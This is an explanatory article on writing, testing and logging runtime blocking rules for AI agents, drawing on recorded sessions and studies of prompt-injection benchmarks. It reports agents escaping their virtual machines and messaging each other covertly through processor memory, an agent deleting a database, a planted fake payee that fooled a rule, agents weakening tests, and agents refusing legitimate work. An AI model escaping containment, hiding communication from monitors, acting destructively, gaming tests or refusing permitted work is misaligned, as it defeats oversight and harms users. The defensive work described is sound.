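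OpenAI has since relied more on limiting what agents can reach. After the September incident, it paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. When training resumed on 1 October, the models no longer had access to the live internet. They work with stored copies of web pages instead, so a model that tries to search a government site during training should find only a copy.

This measure can work without anyone reading a transcript in time, but only if the isolation holds. Engadget reports that when OpenAI set its own agents to test the new environment, the agents found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them and a hidden way to message each other through a processor's temporary memory. OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and gave its monitors new checks for agents that try to collaborate.

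## Using past transcripts to write and test blocking rules

OpenAI ran Codex's automatic review over recorded runs from the July attack to find out what the check would have done. Transcripts can contribute to prevention indirectly, by helping people write or improve the checks applied to later sessions.

### From a harmful call to a blocking rule

To prevent a second lost database, the administrator of the disk-cleanup server can start with the harmful call, the request for `rm -rf /srv/old-data` in entry e6. A search of other stored sessions may turn up similar deletions by other commands, such as `find` with its `-delete` option.

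Based on the listing in e5, the administrator then writes a rule that blocks the deletion of any directory whose recorded listing includes `PG_VERSION`. This rule is more precise than the earlier script's ban on `rm` under `/srv`.

The next step is to run the rule over stored sessions. A script takes each recorded call in order, gives the rule that call and everything before it, and saves the verdict. No model or tool runs, so the rule can use only what the transcript contains. A rule that looked inside the directory would be safer in live use, because it would work even if the agent had never listed the contents. But the administrator couldn't test it on old sessions, because the directories have since changed or disappeared.

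The sessions that inspired a rule are a poor test of it. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules on agents through the operating system. Its first set of rules failed to resolve 28 of 114 test violations. A model revised the rules using evidence from those failures, and the revised rules resolved 26 of the 28 in a rerun. This shows that such rules can be repaired, but not how well the repaired rules would handle new violations. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) avoided the problem by writing its rules from failures on 282 tasks and testing them on 100 others.

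If the results are good, the administrator installs the rule as a hook that logs its verdict but lets every call continue. This tests the rule on the current model, tools and users. Finally, the administrator lets the rule block calls.

The stored sessions remain useful as tests whenever someone edits the rule, alongside regression tests like those of Chawla and Koul. Huo and colleagues report that developers inspect old sessions while debugging but rarely turn what they check into automated tests.

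### How many alarms are right

Harmful calls are usually rare, so even a rule with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 100,000 recorded calls, 20 of them harmful, and its new rule catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The rule would flag 18 harmful calls and about 500 harmless ones.

| | Rule flags | Rule allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
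| Harmful calls | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless calls | 500 | 99,480 | 99,980 |
| All calls | 518 | 99,482 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{18}{18 + 500} \approx 3.5\%.$$

The rule would block about 28 harmless calls for every harmful one. Catching all 20 harmful calls would raise the share of blocked calls that are harmful to only 3.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to about 26%, so the administrator should usually work on false alarms first.

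The 90% is also uncertain because the test included only 20 harmful calls. If the rule caught 18 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The company also has to know which calls were harmful, so reviewers should read the calls the rule flags and a sample of those it allows.

Published tests often contain a far higher share of violations than ordinary work does. *VIGIL* (2026) reports that its monitor caught 69 of 72 rule-breaking runs and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless ones, so about 90% of its alarms were correct. If only one run in 1,000 broke a rule, about 1% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

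### Studies that test rules on recorded sessions

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five general rules entirely on past runs. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out or changing a device's settings. The runs came from AgentDojo, a public test in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads.

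With GPT-4o as the agent's model, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking.

This happened partly because each AgentDojo recording has only one message from the user, at the start, so nobody could approve an action that the agent proposed later. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of action. In τ-bench, a customer-service test with more conversation, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. To test a rule about approvals, a company needs sessions in which people had a chance to approve actions.

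A more specific rule allowed a bank transfer only if the payee had already appeared in the customer's account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, though there were only 25 such runs. It also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

An attacker can exploit a rule that trusts the session's history. When the researchers added a line that looked like account data and named the attacker as a payee, 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs passed the check. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. After that change, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. Tests on unaltered transcripts would have shown no difference between the two versions.

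Software can also learn the rules from past sessions. *ProbGuard* (2025) models how likely an agent is to move from one situation to another, and intervenes before a predicted violation. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) instead trains a classifier on the order of an agent's calls and the origin of each argument, such as the user's prompt or an email. When the classifier can't decide, the system relies on a list of previously used values and on a language model.

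The evaluation used 5,380 recorded runs, 2,081 of which contained a successful attack. Each part of the data was tested with a system trained on the rest. The system allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. Only 3.1% of the actions had to go to the language model for a decision.

Dai and Wang turned old failures into instructions instead of blocking rules. They condensed 461 failed runs of coding agents into 15 rules, such as one against weakening a test to make it pass. They tested these rules on 100 tasks, each containing a trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code attempted each task three times without the rules and three times after receiving the relevant ones.

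| Result | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs in which the agent refused legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgments. The instructions clearly helped, but the harness did not enforce them, and more than a quarter of the runs still went wrong.

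### What the agent does after a refusal

The main limit of testing a new rule on old transcripts is that they don't show how the agent would have responded to being blocked. If a rule had blocked the deletion in e6, the agent might have asked the user about `old-data`, deleted some logs instead, or tried `find /srv/old-data -delete`. The transcript continues with e7, in which the deletion succeeds, so it can't show which of these would have happened. Kekatos and colleagues state this limit in their own study.

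Testing on past transcripts can also make a rule look better than it is. Sequeira and Iqbal count an attack as blocked if their system refuses any action up to and including the harmful one. If the refused action was an earlier, harmless step, a live agent might still have completed the attack.

Replaying fixed transcripts does have an advantage when comparing rules, because every rule receives the same calls. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses replay in this way to estimate what different policies would decide about the same proposed actions. To find out what happens next, however, a model has to run:

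| Method | What follows the refusal | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Running the rule over a transcript | The old session continues as if the call had run | Whether the rule fires |
| Full re-execution | The harness receives the refusal, but the model's replies still come from the record | Whether the harness handles a refusal correctly |
| Partial re-execution with a live model | The model responds to the refusal and can request new calls | What the agent tends to do next from that point |
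| New sessions with the rule installed | The whole session runs live | How often agents retry, recover or give up |

For the disk-cleanup session, a developer could restore the conversation up to e6, return a refusal and let the model continue from there many times, each time in a sandbox with a fresh copy of `/srv`. If the agent asks the user about the directory, the transcript has no recorded answer, so a person or another model has to invent one.

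*ActPlane* reports a test of this kind with 190 prepared traces of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. The researchers replayed each trace and then let the agent take up to five more steps. When the system explained what was wrong, it detected 77.2% of the violations, and the agent then complied in 97.7% of those cases. When the system gave a generic denial, it detected 75.4%, and the agent complied in 31.4% of those cases.

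These figures cover warnings and stopped processes as well as refusals, and a language model judged the results. The test also couldn't show whether an agent returned to the forbidden action after its fifth step. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a rule's author should write the refusal message as carefully as the rule.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ran whole new sessions in which five Qwen models worked on customer-service tasks with simulated users, while a program checked every tool call against a fixed policy. When a call broke the policy, the agent in some runs was told only that the call had not run. In other runs, it was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint.

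| Result | Denial only | Denial with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without the guard, the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks. The low recovery rates are compatible with the 97.7% in *ActPlane*, where an agent could comply by dropping the forbidden action. Here, the agent had to meet the missing requirement, such as getting the customer's confirmation, and then carry out the action. For many denied actions, the agent had no legitimate way to do that.

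The agents often retried a blocked call. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when it was not told why they were blocked. Transcripts of unguarded sessions contain none of these retries, so a company that tested the same policy only on those transcripts would underestimate how often the guard had to act.

### Unrecorded harms and changed agents

A company can't use its own transcripts to test a rule against a harm that doesn't appear in them. It can borrow examples from other companies or write its own. It can also block every action it hasn't explicitly allowed, including unfamiliar ones.

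In a separate security test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission only to read data. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of the harmless tasks that failed required the agents to change something.

Some harmful steps leave no evidence in the transcript. *VIGIL* reports misses in which the important steps ran inside a script, so the monitor had no record of them. A rule tested on such a session may not flag it, and the person checking the results may also think the session was harmless.

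Past sessions also become less representative when the model, tools or users change. When Kekatos and colleagues applied their rules to recordings from 22 model versions, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false alarms from 16.7% to 34.8%. Sequeira and Iqbal found a similar problem with new tasks. Their trained system allowed 64.4% of harmless runs on the original public test tasks, compared with 96.4% on their own data. It still blocked 90.9% of the attacks.

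After a major update, an administrator should therefore rerun the rule on recent sessions and compare its alarms with the old results. If the update renamed a tool, the rule may stop firing, and a sudden absence of alarms could be the only sign.

### What a check should record

People can improve a blocking rule only if they know what it decided and why. For each call, the check should save the proposed action, the verdict, the rule's version and the reason. In the disk-cleanup session, an entry could look like this:

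```json
{"time":"14:07:19","call_id":"c3","tool":"shell","input":{"command":"rm -rf /srv/old-data"},"verdict":"deny","rule":"protect-databases","rule_version":4,"reason":"Directory contains PG_VERSION","evidence":["PG_VERSION","base","global","pg_wal"]}
```

The identifier `c3` connects the verdict to the call in the transcript. The version lets a reviewer rerun the rule as it was that day, and the saved evidence is needed because the directory may have changed since. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine adds any required human approval to this list. It also recommends that a separate policy layer, rather than the model's reasoning, make and record the decision.

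The check should log the calls it allows as well as the calls it blocks. Reviewers need the blocked calls to find false alarms and the allowed calls to find harmful ones that the rule missed. If the check crashes, it should record an error instead of a verdict, especially if the harness then lets the call through.

If the records are detailed enough, someone else can verify the guard's decisions. Sankar and colleagues replayed the records of their guarded sessions and reproduced all 7,720 verdicts. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes two versions of a policy, one that runs alongside the agent and one that an auditor can run on stored traces. The two versions agreed on all 720 test traces. This shows that both apply the same policy, but the policy could still be wrong.

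### A file edit and a payment

Whether a company needs a blocking check depends largely on whether it can reverse the action. Suppose the rule with 518 alarms covers edits to files under version control. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 17 hours. If undoing a bad edit takes ten minutes, the rule saves three hours of repairs on the 18 bad edits it catches. The company would do better to record the edits and undo the bad ones.

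Now suppose the same rule covers payments to outside accounts, and each harmful payment costs the company $2,000 that it can't recover. The 17 hours of review save $36,000 if the reviewer makes the right decision each time. In this case the company needs a check before the payment, because a transcript would only help it trace the money afterwards.

A rule could allow small payments to known suppliers and require a person to confirm the rest. In the system built by Sankar and colleagues, a confirmation covers only the exact action the user approved and works only once, so the agent can't use approval for a $50 refund to send $5,000 or to send the $50 twice.

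Their system also records an approved call before running it. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether a payment went through, the check finds that entry and keeps the agent from automatically paying again.

A file edit can become as hard to reverse as a payment if other software acts on it immediately. For example, if a server loads a new price list as soon as the agent saves it, customers may buy at the wrong prices before anyone restores the old file. The company can still let the agent edit freely, but it needs to check the list before the server loads it.
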